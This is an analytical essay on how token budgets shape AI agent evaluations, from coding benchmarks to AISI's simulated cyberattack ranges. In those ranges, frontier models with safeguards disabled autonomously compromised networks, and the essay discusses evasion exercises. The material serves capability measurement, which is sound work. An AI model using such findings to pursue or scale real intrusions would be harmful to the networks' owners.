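Most of the disagreement comes from where the comparisons start. McFadyen and colleagues begin at 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. The other SWE-Bench Pro comparison ends at 10 million tokens, so the two do not overlap. Both statements can be true if the curve climbs steeply up to several million tokens and then bends.

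Either starting point can be defended as usual practice. TerminalBench sets a time limit for each task, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, with a median of 15 minutes. McFadyen and colleagues converted these limits into a range of about 930,000 to 7.3 million tokens. AISI's 1 million is near the bottom of that range, and the post describes 10 million tokens as ten times what public evaluations of TerminalBench typically report. Since half of the tasks have a limit of 15 minutes or less, the lower starting point is probably closer to what most tasks receive.

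It is unclear from the post whether the 25% gain is relative or in percentage points. The six models averaged about 66% on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, so their average at 1 million would have been about 41% if the gain was 25 points, or about 53% if it was relative. Either way, an evaluator who allows only 1 million tokens would considerably understate what the models can do with 10 million. On SWE-Bench Pro, raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million would add almost nothing, at least with this scaffold.

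The rule about repeated answers helps explain why. Of the runs without feedback, 92% on SWE-Bench Pro ended because the agent began repeating its answer, and only 8% ran out of tokens, compared with 34% on TerminalBench. A higher limit cannot change a run that stops well before the old one. The flat end of the SWE-Bench Pro curve is therefore evidence that these agents settled on an answer, but it doesn't show what they could have done with the remaining tokens if something had made them continue.

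### Whether the ability to check explains the difference

AISI proposes that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. An agent that can tell whether an attempt worked can abandon a failed idea, try another, and keep the right answer when it finds one. Capture-the-flag tasks give agents an unusually clear way to check their work.

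Several of the results fit this pattern. Agents score higher with larger budgets on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, where they can run code. On HealthBench, where they have no tools and no way to test medical advice, their scores stay flat as the budget grows.

Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro fit less well. On the exam, agents answer from knowledge and reasoning alone, with no tools to test an answer, yet larger budgets added 8.3 points even when the agents received no feedback. Part of this gain may come from the scoring, which gives credit if any submitted answer is correct, so an agent with a larger budget can submit more answers without knowing which is right. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents can run the software they are changing, yet the last near-doubling of the budget barely improved their results. Running code may be a poor check on these tasks. When McFadyen and colleagues told the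 agents whether each submission was correct, success on SWE-Bench Pro improved significantly, so the agents had evidently missed some of their own errors.

The runs with and without feedback provide a direct test of AISI's explanation, since they use the same questions and models and differ only in feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, a larger budget raised scores by 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it, which is the study's best support for the explanation. The gains with and without feedback were nearly the same on FrontierMath (11.9 and 11.4 points) and TerminalBench (1.2 and 1.3). These results are equally consistent with agents already being able to check their work on those tasks and with feedback making no difference to the value of extra tokens there.

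The HealthBench result is the hardest to explain by missing feedback. Even when the agent learned after each answer how many of the available points it had earned, the larger budget added only 0.5 points, so missing feedback cannot be the whole reason for the plateau. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may lack the necessary medical knowledge, the scaffold may suit the task badly, or the automatic grader may have reached its limits. The feedback was also limited, because a score alone does not show which part of the agent's advice was wrong.

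*Beyond Success Rate* (July 2026) provides some independent evidence. It used one testing system for Cybench and for Boss of the SOC, in which agents investigate a recorded attack by searching logs. Success on Cybench's attack tasks rose steadily as the agents spent more. On the investigations, the strongest models were close to their best results within about 20 tool calls. The paper attributes good defensive work to disciplined searching rather than a large reasoning budget.

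This is consistent with AISI's view in that capturing a flag confirms that an attack worked, whereas a mistaken reading of a log may look sensible to the agent that made it. But attack and defence differ in other ways too. If the answer to an investigation lies in a few log entries, the agent may need only a few good queries. Once it has the answer, it gains nothing from further searching, however well it can check its work.

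McFadyen and colleagues state the idea more broadly than AISI does. They suggest that what matters is whether a benchmark lets a model use extra compute productively through longer search, revision, tool use or checking. This version covers more of the results but is hard to test, because any flat curve can be explained by saying that the benchmark offered too little opportunity. A sharper experiment would take a task that responds well to larger budgets, such as a FrontierMath problem, and remove the agent's means of checking without changing the problem. AISI still lists where compute reliably increases capability, and why, as an open question.

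### Budgets that made little difference

In March, AISI noted that METR's results might mean such gains do not extend to all software tasks. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, more than in any of its earlier tests. It then calculated the model's time horizon for a range of smaller budgets. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model used its tokens productively, but the effect beyond 5 million was modest. METR concluded that the models it had compared in this way were unlikely to benefit from higher budgets.

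METR accessed the model through an interface that lacked a feature its scaffold normally uses, so each action consumed more tokens than usual. Five million tokens in this test are therefore not equivalent to 5 million in AISI's. The early slowdown is also more striking when measured in actions, because the model had taken fewer by that point than it normally would have with that many tokens.

METR also considered whether its tasks had become too easy to reveal further improvement. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes. A hypothetical agent that matched the best recorded performance on every task would have reached about 10 hours. That second figure is inflated because it selects lucky runs after the fact, but METR was confident that meaningfully higher scores were possible. Harder tasks remained, and extra tokens did little to make them achievable.

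A second test is more direct because it used new runs with a higher limit. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared general scaffolds with those AI developers build for their own models. Claude Opus 4.5 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, with 8 million tokens per attempt. Its performance had not clearly levelled off by that limit, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens. The preliminary time horizon barely changed.

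METR's test shows how a curve can still be climbing at the token cap even if raising the cap would not raise the score. Its agents could see how many tokens they had left, and METR had suspected that an agent running short might rush to submit answers, causing a sudden rise at the end. METR did observe a late rise for some models in the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max comparison, and traced it to a reminder to submit that they received when their tokens were nearly gone. With a larger budget, the reminder and the rise both come later. METR does not establish that this happened with Opus 4.5, but the possibility is a reason to distrust a rise late in a curve when agents can submit unfinished answers. Capture-the-flag scores are less vulnerable because an agent cannot submit a flag it has not found.

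Opus 4.5 was also one of the ten models in AISI's data, and its curve on the hacking suite was still rising at 50 million tokens. The same model gave opposite results on different tasks with different scaffolds. Subject matter alone probably does not explain the difference, because METR's suite includes some cybersecurity tasks and some software work also uses very large budgets. On MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, AISI reports that a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not.

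METR tried GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in a simple scaffold that used compaction, meaning that it summarised its own history. Preliminary results suggested that the model did worse there than in METR's standard scaffold, but METR had spent much less time refining the simple one. A model's apparent ability to use a large budget may therefore depend on how well developers have built its scaffold for long runs.

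Some hacking results also show little benefit from larger budgets. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* reports a negligible gain on Cybench, and *CTFExplorer* reports no consistent gain for GPT-5.2. Yet GPT-5.2 Codex, a coding version of that model, was among the models still improving at 50 million tokens in AISI's suite. One possible reason is that a struggling agent in *CTFExplorer* could use its tokens to start further agents, whereas a longer AISI run gave one agent more time to correct itself.

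In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a commentary on AI testing, joelbkr observes that performance in a single attempt typically plateaus, even when time is plotted on a logarithmic scale, and that a larger number of shorter attempts can do better.

### When longer work lowers accuracy

Longer runs can also reduce performance. As evidence, McFadyen and colleagues cite *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., 2025) and *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025). In their own set-up, they limited the model to 16,000 tokens of reasoning each time the scaffold called it, because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks at that level.

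That limit is separate from the budget for the whole run. An agent with 50 million tokens can think briefly before each of many actions and learn from every result, whereas an agent that thinks much longer before a single answer gets no new information while it thinks. Evidence that long reasoning hurts therefore does not carry over directly to long runs of short steps.

This harm cannot show up on a budget curve, because each run keeps its best score. This lenient scoring made the most difference on HealthBench, where models without feedback would find a good answer and then move to a worse one. On a capture-the-flag task, a long, cluttered history might keep the agent from ever finding the flag, but the curve would only show a plateau.

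## Long simulated network attacks at tens of millions of tokens

The steps in a cyber range form a chain, so an agent that can't get past one step never reaches the later ones, whereas the tasks in a capture-the-flag suite are independent. Ranges also use far more tokens. AISI allows up to 100 million in a range run, twice its cap for capture-the-flag tasks. These runs are slow and expensive, so AISI usually has only five to twelve per model on each network. That is enough for a case study of how a few agents handled a particular network, but not for a precise success rate.

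### Two ranges and two ways to score them

The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines. AISI groups the range's 32 steps into nine milestones and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the whole range. Cooling Tower, a second AISI range, simulates an attack on industrial control systems in seven steps. An evaluator can count the steps an agent completes and also the runs in which it completes every step.

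A small improvement can change the number of finished runs a great deal. Take an agent with the same chance *q* of getting past each step of The Last Ones before its budget runs out. It finishes with probability *q*³², and the average number of steps it completes is

*q* + *q*² + … + *q*³² = *q*(1 − *q*³²) / (1 − *q*).

With *q* at 96.3%, the agent finishes 30% of its runs and averages 18 steps. With *q* at 98.4%, it finishes 60% and averages 25 steps. If a larger budget slightly improves the agent's chance at each obstacle, the number of finished runs can double while the average number of steps rises by about a third.

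### Results from April and May 2026

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, with a cap of 100 million tokens per run. No model had finished it before. Mythos Preview averaged 22 completed steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps describes few of its individual runs well. Its three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, and the other seven averaged about 18, only two more than Opus 4.6's average. About four-fifths of the gap between the two models comes from those three complete runs. An agent with the same chance of success at every step would average 18 steps across all its runs if it completed 30% of them. Mythos Preview's higher average might mean that the hardest steps come late in the chain, but with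 ten runs a difference of this size could easily be chance.

AISI also plotted the average number of steps completed against tokens used. Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each have ten runs up to 100 million tokens. For Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex, the average covers 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five after that, and for GPT-5.3-Codex it drops from ten runs to five. Averaging over fewer runs can move a curve even when no agent completes another step. If 15 runs average nine steps at 10 million tokens, and the five that continue average ten, the curve rises by one step there.

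The oldest models on the chart, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, had only 10 million tokens per run. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* describes AISI's later version of the chart, in which the curves for older models such as GPT-4o flatten out early while those for the newest climb steeply past 1 million tokens. The two groups therefore differ even within the budgets that both received. The chart doesn't show what GPT-4o would have done with another 90 million tokens, but it seems unlikely to have gone much further after levelling off so early.

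AISI then received a later saved version (checkpoint) of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports results for this checkpoint and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table adds 95% confidence intervals, calculated with the standard exact method for a small number of independent runs.

| Range | Model | Runs finished | 95% interval for the true rate |
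|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, older checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

The newer checkpoint finished twice as many runs of The Last Ones as the older one, but this alone is weak evidence that it is more capable. If the two were equally capable and finished nine of their twenty combined runs, a gap of three or more would still appear about 37% of the time. Cooling Tower adds some support, because the older checkpoint had failed to complete it and the newer one was the first model to finish both ranges.

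Even the earlier failure on Cooling Tower provided little evidence about attacks on industrial equipment, because Mythos Preview got stuck in parts of the range that consist of ordinary IT systems, according to AISI. An agent might be capable of the industrial steps and still score nothing on them because it never reaches them. The same problem affects any budget curve from a range, since the height of the curve depends heavily on where the hardest step is.

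The count for GPT-5.5 also changed between reports. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives AISI's earlier figure as 2 of 10 runs, while the May post gives 3 of 10. A one-run difference matters little here, but it is a reason not to rank models by such counts.

### Whether Mythos Preview had stopped improving

AISI said in April that Mythos Preview kept making progress up to 100 million tokens, and that it expected more progress beyond that. McFadyen and colleagues reused AISI's data on five models in The Last Ones, but found that Mythos Preview had plateaued within the same budget. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, had also plateaued, while GPT-5.1 Codex, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were still improving.

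Some of this disagreement arises because two checkpoints share a name. AISI's April statement is about the older checkpoint, and McFadyen and colleagues used the newer one. This difference can't fully explain the disagreement, however, because AISI repeated its expectation in May, in the post introducing the newer checkpoint's results. It said that performance on the ranges would likely still improve beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models.

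The more useful explanation is that few of the newer checkpoint's runs had room to improve, because a run that has completed all 32 steps can go no higher. The newer checkpoint finished six of ten runs in AISI's test, so one would expect about two of the five runs that McFadyen and colleagues analysed to be unfinished. Under their plateau rule, one extra step in any of the five runs during the last doubling of the budget, from 50 million to 100 million tokens, would have counted as continued growth. The plateau may therefore mean only that two runs made no progress in that interval. If each had an even chance of completing another step, neither would do so a quarter of the time.

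The plateau for Sonnet 4.5 is much stronger evidence of a limit. All five of its runs were unfinished and could have gone further, but none did. If each run had the same even chance of advancing, all five would fail to advance only about 3% of the time.

McFadyen and colleagues similarly suggest that Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limits of its ability, while Mythos Preview levelled off at a high but imperfect average. Both curves are flat at the end, but an evaluator should respond to them differently. Sonnet 4.5 still had steps left to complete and seemed unable to use more tokens to complete them. The Last Ones had become nearly too short to measure how much a larger budget would help the newer Mythos checkpoint, so testing it on a longer or harder range would be more informative than further runs on the same one.

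AISI's forecast could still be correct for the newer checkpoint, since four of that checkpoint's ten runs had not finished. Letting those four continue to 200 million tokens would test it directly. If the plateau means that no run advanced after 50 million tokens, then any of the five runs that finished did so within the first 50 million and did not need the second half of the allowance.

### Where agents get stuck

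Progress also stopped early for *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two of them on The Last Ones, with ten runs each and the usual cap of 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, used slightly fewer tokens on average to reach step 7 than any other model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and ended about as far along as Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro finished below Sonnet 4.5.

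If AISI had ended every run around the time GLM-5.2 reached step 7, GLM-5.2 would have looked at least as good as models that went on to complete far more of the range. A small token budget favors agents that get through the early steps quickly. A larger budget also tests how well they handle the later steps, which early speed predicted poorly.

AISI points out that such curves don't show why an agent stalled. The agent may lack the skill for one step, or it may be unable to keep planning and acting over such a long run. Extra tokens probably won't help an agent that lacks the skill, but one that has lost track of its work in a long history might recover with better memory or a fresh start.

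An evaluator could separate these explanations by starting new runs just before the difficult step, with a short, accurate summary of what has happened so far. If the agent then gets past the step, the length of the original run was probably the problem, but if it fails repeatedly, the step itself is the more likely cause. GLM-5.2's stall after step 11 would be a good case for this test.

Runs with the same token cap can also differ greatly in price. According to AISI, a run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices, the same run would cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The price of one Opus run would therefore buy about 71 runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro, but 71 runs may get no further than ten if they all stop at the same obstacle.

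### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy. The Last Ones contains a route that its designers planted for the agent to find. Zero Energy has no planted route and has stronger security controls, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026). The agent had to gain administrative control over the research section of a fictional company's network. Experts took five months to design, build and secure the range, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*, and AISI had expected it to remain a challenge for much longer than it did.

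OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed, and that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt. These results leave less uncertainty about the true success rates than those from The Last Ones. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were 78%, it would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs, so its true rate under these conditions is probably higher.

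Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* gives the median resources that a successful run required.

| Model | Runs solved | Median tokens | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 73.1 million | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | — | 42.6 hours | $429 |

All twelve of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs succeeded, but six needed at least the median of 73.1 million tokens. AISI's capture-the-flag cap of 50 million would have stopped those six and limited the success rate to at most 50%. The effect might be somewhat smaller if the agent would have used fewer tokens under a tighter limit. Even so, this is good evidence that a budget most evaluators would consider generous can hide a capability that the model shows reliably with more tokens.

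The runs also varied widely. Fakti.bg reports one by GPT-6.2 Astra that took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, roughly a third of the median time and cost. It would have used around 22 million tokens at the average price per token implied by the median figures. An evaluator who capped runs at 25 million tokens might have seen an occasional success and concluded that the model was unreliable, when the cap caused most of the failures.

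Both Astra models solved the range every time, so the newer one, GPT-6.2 Astra, improved only in time and cost. It took a little over a third as long as the older model and cost about 39% as much. Token use may not have fallen by the same proportion as cost, because the two models' token prices may differ.

### What the failure of GPT-5.6 Sol can show

GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes on Zero Energy, while its successors solved it in every completed run. This is a large difference between models, but Sol's failures alone don't establish that no token budget would have been enough. Whether a larger budget would have helped depends on how many tokens Sol had and whether it was still making progress when its runs ended.

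If Sol's runs ended at 50 million tokens, their failure would be unremarkable, because at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs had not succeeded by that point either. If Sol had used 300 million tokens and made no progress over the last 200 million, a shortage of tokens would be a poor explanation for the failure. The all-or-nothing result is the same in both cases, but a record of intermediate progress, like the one AISI plots for The Last Ones, would distinguish them.

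Sol's record on the easier range makes its failure harder to interpret. In AISI's comparison with open-weight models, Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Sol could evidently sustain a long attack when a planted route existed, but Zero Energy also required other skills. Help Net Security quotes AISI's description of the Astra models forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

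That description suggests a difference in ability more than a simple shortage of tokens. An agent searching for a route that someone planted can make progress by checking more places, which extra tokens allow. Where no route was planted, the agent may have to work out an approach it has never seen, and checking more places may not help if it fails to form the right idea. But a larger budget also allows more experiments, and AISI notes that larger budgets, better scaffolds or human guidance could improve the results on Zero Energy, possibly including Sol's.

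### An unintended head start

A configuration mistake made Zero Energy easier than AISI had planned. The agents were supposed to break into the outer systems before they could reach the protected ones, but they could reach internal services from the start, although they still had no login credentials. In a statement that Mathur quotes, AISI calls this a position of "assumed compromise", meaning that the test began as if an attacker had already gained a foothold.

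The Last Ones and Cooling Tower also start after initial access, but by design. In Zero Energy, the mistake affects the measured budgets as well as the claim of success. The median of 73.1 million tokens excludes getting past the outer systems, so the complete exercise would presumably take more, and some runs might fail at that first stage. AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation and to test starting positions outside and inside the network separately, which would show how much of the total budget goes to gaining access.

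The error doesn't explain the difference between Sol and the Astra models unless it helped some of them more than others. The comparison between a 50-million-token cap and a larger one for GPT-6.2 Astra is also still valid, as long as the conclusion is limited to the exercise the model actually performed.

### How far the ranges represent real networks

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no active defenders and lack defensive tools that many companies use. Agents face no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore limited its April conclusion to small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems to which an attacker already has access. It could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network.

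The lack of defenders affects the shape of the budget curve too. On an undefended range, an agent can fail a hundred times and lose only tokens. In a real network, each attempt also carries some risk that somebody will notice and shut the attack down. Adding defenders to the constant-chance model, in which an agent needs *τ* tokens on average, shows how much this could matter. Let the defenders have a constant chance of stopping the agent, which would take *δ* tokens on average. The chance that the agent succeeds within *t* tokens, before anyone stops it, is

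*P*(*t*) = [*δ* / (*τ* + *δ*)] · [1 − exp(−*t*/*τ* − *t*/*δ*)].

The agent's chance of success can never exceed *δ*/(*τ* + *δ*), however large the budget. If *τ* and *δ* are both 50 million, the limit is 50%. The agent has a 49% chance of success with 100 million tokens, and a budget ten times larger adds less than one percentage point. Without defenders, the same agent would have an 86% chance with 100 million tokens and would approach 100% with a larger budget. These numbers are invented, and real defenders may be quicker or slower. But if defenders can end an attack, a curve measured on an undefended range will overstate how much extra tokens improve the chance of success against them.

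Zero Energy is closer to a defended network. Its machines ran automated protection, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture. But no person or AI system responded to alerts, and AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because they did not work well in the simulation. The software also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Like the earlier ranges, the network was small. It had no real users and none of the cloud identity-management services that most organisations now rely on.

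Some of these omissions make the range easier, but others may make it harder. Real networks often contain old, neglected systems that Zero Energy lacked, and one of them might give an attacker a much shorter route. But a larger network also gives an agent more to examine, which could use up tokens without bringing it closer to its goal. The median of 73.1 million tokens is therefore a poor estimate of what an attack on an actual company would require, and it isn't clear whether it is too high or too low.

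AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which is appropriate for measuring what the models can do. Members of the public should not expect the same results from the released versions with the same budget, because the safeguards could block or interrupt the work. According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the test did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own.

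Results for the same models are more mixed in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers FrontierCyber, the company's own set of hacking evaluations. In the shorter exercises, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of its attempts at simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For finding and exploiting software flaws, the figures were 100% and 85%. These are average success rates, so they don't show how much either model gained from a larger budget, and GPT-6 Astra could not have scored above 100% with one.

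On the evasion exercises, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. If these exercises measure how well a model avoids detection, as their name suggests, the two models were almost equal at the skill that undefended ranges don't test, even though their results on Zero Energy were far apart. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack its fully hardened targets. AISI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened", so this doesn't contradict the Zero Energy result. But it is a reason not to assume that an agent that reliably defeats one secure network will defeat another if given enough tokens.

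## Human task time, token needs and time horizons

In its July 2026 post, AISI examined whether the time a skilled person needs for a task can help evaluators estimate in advance how many tokens an agent will need. It plotted human time against the fewest tokens any observed agent had used to solve each task, for 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The capture-the-flag data come from 11 models released between April 2025 and April 2026, and the software data from 20 models going back to March 2023. In both sets, tasks that took people longer generally took agents more tokens, though with a lot of scatter.

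### Reading the exponent

AISI describes the trend as a power law. If *h* is the human time in hours and *c* is the number of tokens for a one-hour task, then the tokens for any task are roughly

*T* = *c* · *h*^*b*,

with an exponent *b* of about 0.7 to 1.0. At an exponent of 1, a task that takes a person 60 times longer costs the agent 60 times as many tokens. At 0.7 it costs 60^0.7, or about 18 times as many. AISI's main text says that tokens rise in proportion to human time, which is true only at the top of this range.

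A footnote in the same post gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. These figures rise faster with task length than the fitted exponent implies. The table assumes that a one-hour task takes 1 million to 10 million tokens and uses the power law to extrapolate to shorter and longer tasks, counting a week as 40 hours of work.

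| Human time | AISI's round figure | Exponent 0.7 | Exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Thousands | 57,000–570,000 | 17,000–170,000 |
| 1 hour | Millions | 1M–10M | 1M–10M |
| 40 hours | Billions | 13M–130M | 40M–400M |

Even a generous reading of AISI's figures for a minute and an hour, 10,000 and 1 million tokens, requires token needs to grow as human task time raised to the power of 1.12. Going from 10 million tokens for an hour to 1 billion for a 40-hour week requires an exponent of 1.25. If AISI meant all 168 hours of a calendar week, an exponent of 1, meaning tokens grow in proportion to time, could give 1.7 billion tokens, but only when starting from 10 million for an hour.

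Individual results don't support the round figures well either. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours and needs at least 30 million tokens. That is 1.5 million tokens per expert hour, which fits the round figures. On the MirrorCode benchmark, a model used up to 1 billion tokens on work that AISI says would have taken an engineer weeks, so a single week's work would have taken fewer tokens.

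The six longest capture-the-flag tasks fit the round figures even less well. Experts would need between 8 and 12 hours for each, yet AISI reported in May that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, which is at most about 300,000 tokens per human hour. If a one-hour task needs 1 million tokens, even the lower exponent predicts 4.3 million for an 8-hour task. An evaluator who set budgets from the round figures could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

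### Fewest tokens observed and tokens needed

Each point on AISI's plot shows the fewest tokens used in any successful run, so adding runs can lower the point but not raise it. For example, an agent with a constant chance of success per token might need 100 million tokens on average. If every run continues until it succeeds, the shortest of five runs will use 20 million tokens on average, and the shortest of fifty will use 2 million.

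AISI argues that the work a task requires probably sets a minimum number of tokens, because even the successful runs that used the fewest tokens follow the trend. That is plausible, but long tasks might also have higher minimums because fewer models solve them, which leaves fewer successful runs to take the minimum from. This would make the exponent too high.

Tasks that no agent solved don't appear on the plot, which has the opposite effect and lowers the exponent. Suppose the minimum token needs of 10-hour tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10 million and 500 million. The median task needs 71 million tokens. With a cap of 50 million, the evaluator sees only the tasks that can be solved within it, and their median is 22 million. Long tasks then appear to need fewer tokens than they do, and the fitted line is too flat.

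Errors in the human times also flatten the line. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. If random error made up a fifth of the variation in human time on the logarithmic scale, a true exponent of 1 would be estimated as 0.8. AISI labelled the underlying analysis as forthcoming in July and gave the exponent without a confidence interval, so it is hard to tell which of these biases is largest.

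Studies of other kinds of problems have found exponents both above and below 1. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) used a public collection of mathematical programming problems and compared the tokens a model generated per correct answer with the times of the five fastest people. Most exponents were below 1, and for three of the four strongest models the entire 90% confidence interval was below 1. The analysis includes only problems that a model solved fairly reliably, so it omits many that take a lot of tokens, but the result held when the reliability requirement changed.

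*Think Fast* (2026) estimated how hard a problem models can solve without writing out their reasoning, and expressed the difficulty in both human time and reasoning tokens. A tenfold increase in human time corresponded to about a 15-fold increase in reasoning tokens, whereas AISI's exponents would give a 5- to 10-fold increase in tokens. The comparison is loose because an agent's token total includes the text it rereads as well as its reasoning.

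Human time may be a poor guide to how many tokens a single task needs. On the software-repair tasks studied by Bai and colleagues, the rank correlation between expert-rated time and token use was only 0.32. Of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour, and 11.1% of the tasks rated at over an hour used fewer than the average task rated at under 15 minutes. The correlation may be weak partly because the experts sorted tasks into a few broad time bands. Still, an evaluator who bases a token cap on human time should leave a wide margin.

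### How a fixed budget shortens the horizon

AISI sets its time horizons at an 80% success rate rather than 50%. It fits a curve to success rates against human time and finds the point where the curve crosses 80%. In the usual logistic form, the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises,

ln[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = *α* − *β* ln *h*,

so the 80% horizon is exp[(*α* − ln 4)/*β*]. A run that reaches its token cap counts as a failure, which means that the cap can shorten the horizon even if the agent had the skill to finish.

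A hypothetical agent could solve every task in a suite if it had enough tokens. It needs about 1 million tokens for each hour a task takes a human, and for roughly two-thirds of tasks the actual need is within a factor of three of that rate. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, it solves 98% of 15-minute tasks, half of the tasks that take two and a half hours, and 8% of 12-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is one hour. These results look the same as those of an agent that finds long tasks too difficult, but raising the cap to 50 million tokens extends this agent's 80% horizon to about 20 hours.

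According to AISI, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the 2.5-million-token cap. It solved the other one on every attempt after AISI removed the cap, so its earlier failures on that task came from the budget.

The July post gives horizons for "one recent frontier model" and for the frontier as a whole. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found a similar effect with GPT-5.3 Codex at a 50% success rate. The last column of the table converts each increase to a common scale.

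| Source and model | Success rate | Budgets compared | Horizon | Increase per tenfold budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, one recent model | 80% | 2.5M and 50M | 40 minutes to 4 hours | 4.0-fold |
| AISI, frontier in July 2026 | 80% | 2.5M and 50M | 2 hours to 14 hours | 4.5-fold |
| Lyptus Research, GPT-5.3 Codex | 50% | 2M and 10M | 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours | 5.7-fold |

Testing the July frontier with 2.5 million tokens instead of 50 million would have given a horizon one-seventh as long. But the gains from larger budgets are much smaller than the power law would imply if tokens were the only obstacle. With an exponent of 1, a budget 10 times as large would reach tasks 10 times as long, and with an exponent of 0.7, it would reach tasks 27 times as long.

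The likely reason is that the power law describes the fewest tokens any model needed to succeed, whereas an 80% horizon requires one model to succeed most of the time. Many of that model's runs will need far more than the minimum, and some will fail for reasons that more tokens can't fix. A larger budget therefore doesn't necessarily let an agent complete longer tasks. In an extreme case, METR retested Claude Opus 4.5 with four times the token budget and its horizon barely moved, even though AISI found the same link between human time and token needs in METR's tasks.

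### Doubling times at two budgets

Evaluators also use horizons to measure how fast models are improving. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, using a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later performed well above the trend.

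In July, AISI reported that the time-horizon trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The horizon therefore doubles about 1.6 times at the larger budget in the time it takes to double once at the smaller one. This ratio and the 4.7-month doubling time cover different periods, so dividing 4.7 by 1.6 does not give a reliable doubling time of 2.9 months.

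Time horizons grew faster over the past year than the longer average, even at the smaller budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives past-year doubling times of 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million tokens and 40 to 50 days at 50 million, compared with an earlier estimate of 4.7 months, or about 143 days. At the midpoints of these ranges, the past-year doubling time at 2.5 million tokens is shorter than the earlier estimate by a factor of 1.8, and raising the budget to 50 million shortens it by about the same factor again. Attributing the whole difference between 143 and 45 days to tokens would therefore roughly double their effect on a logarithmic scale.

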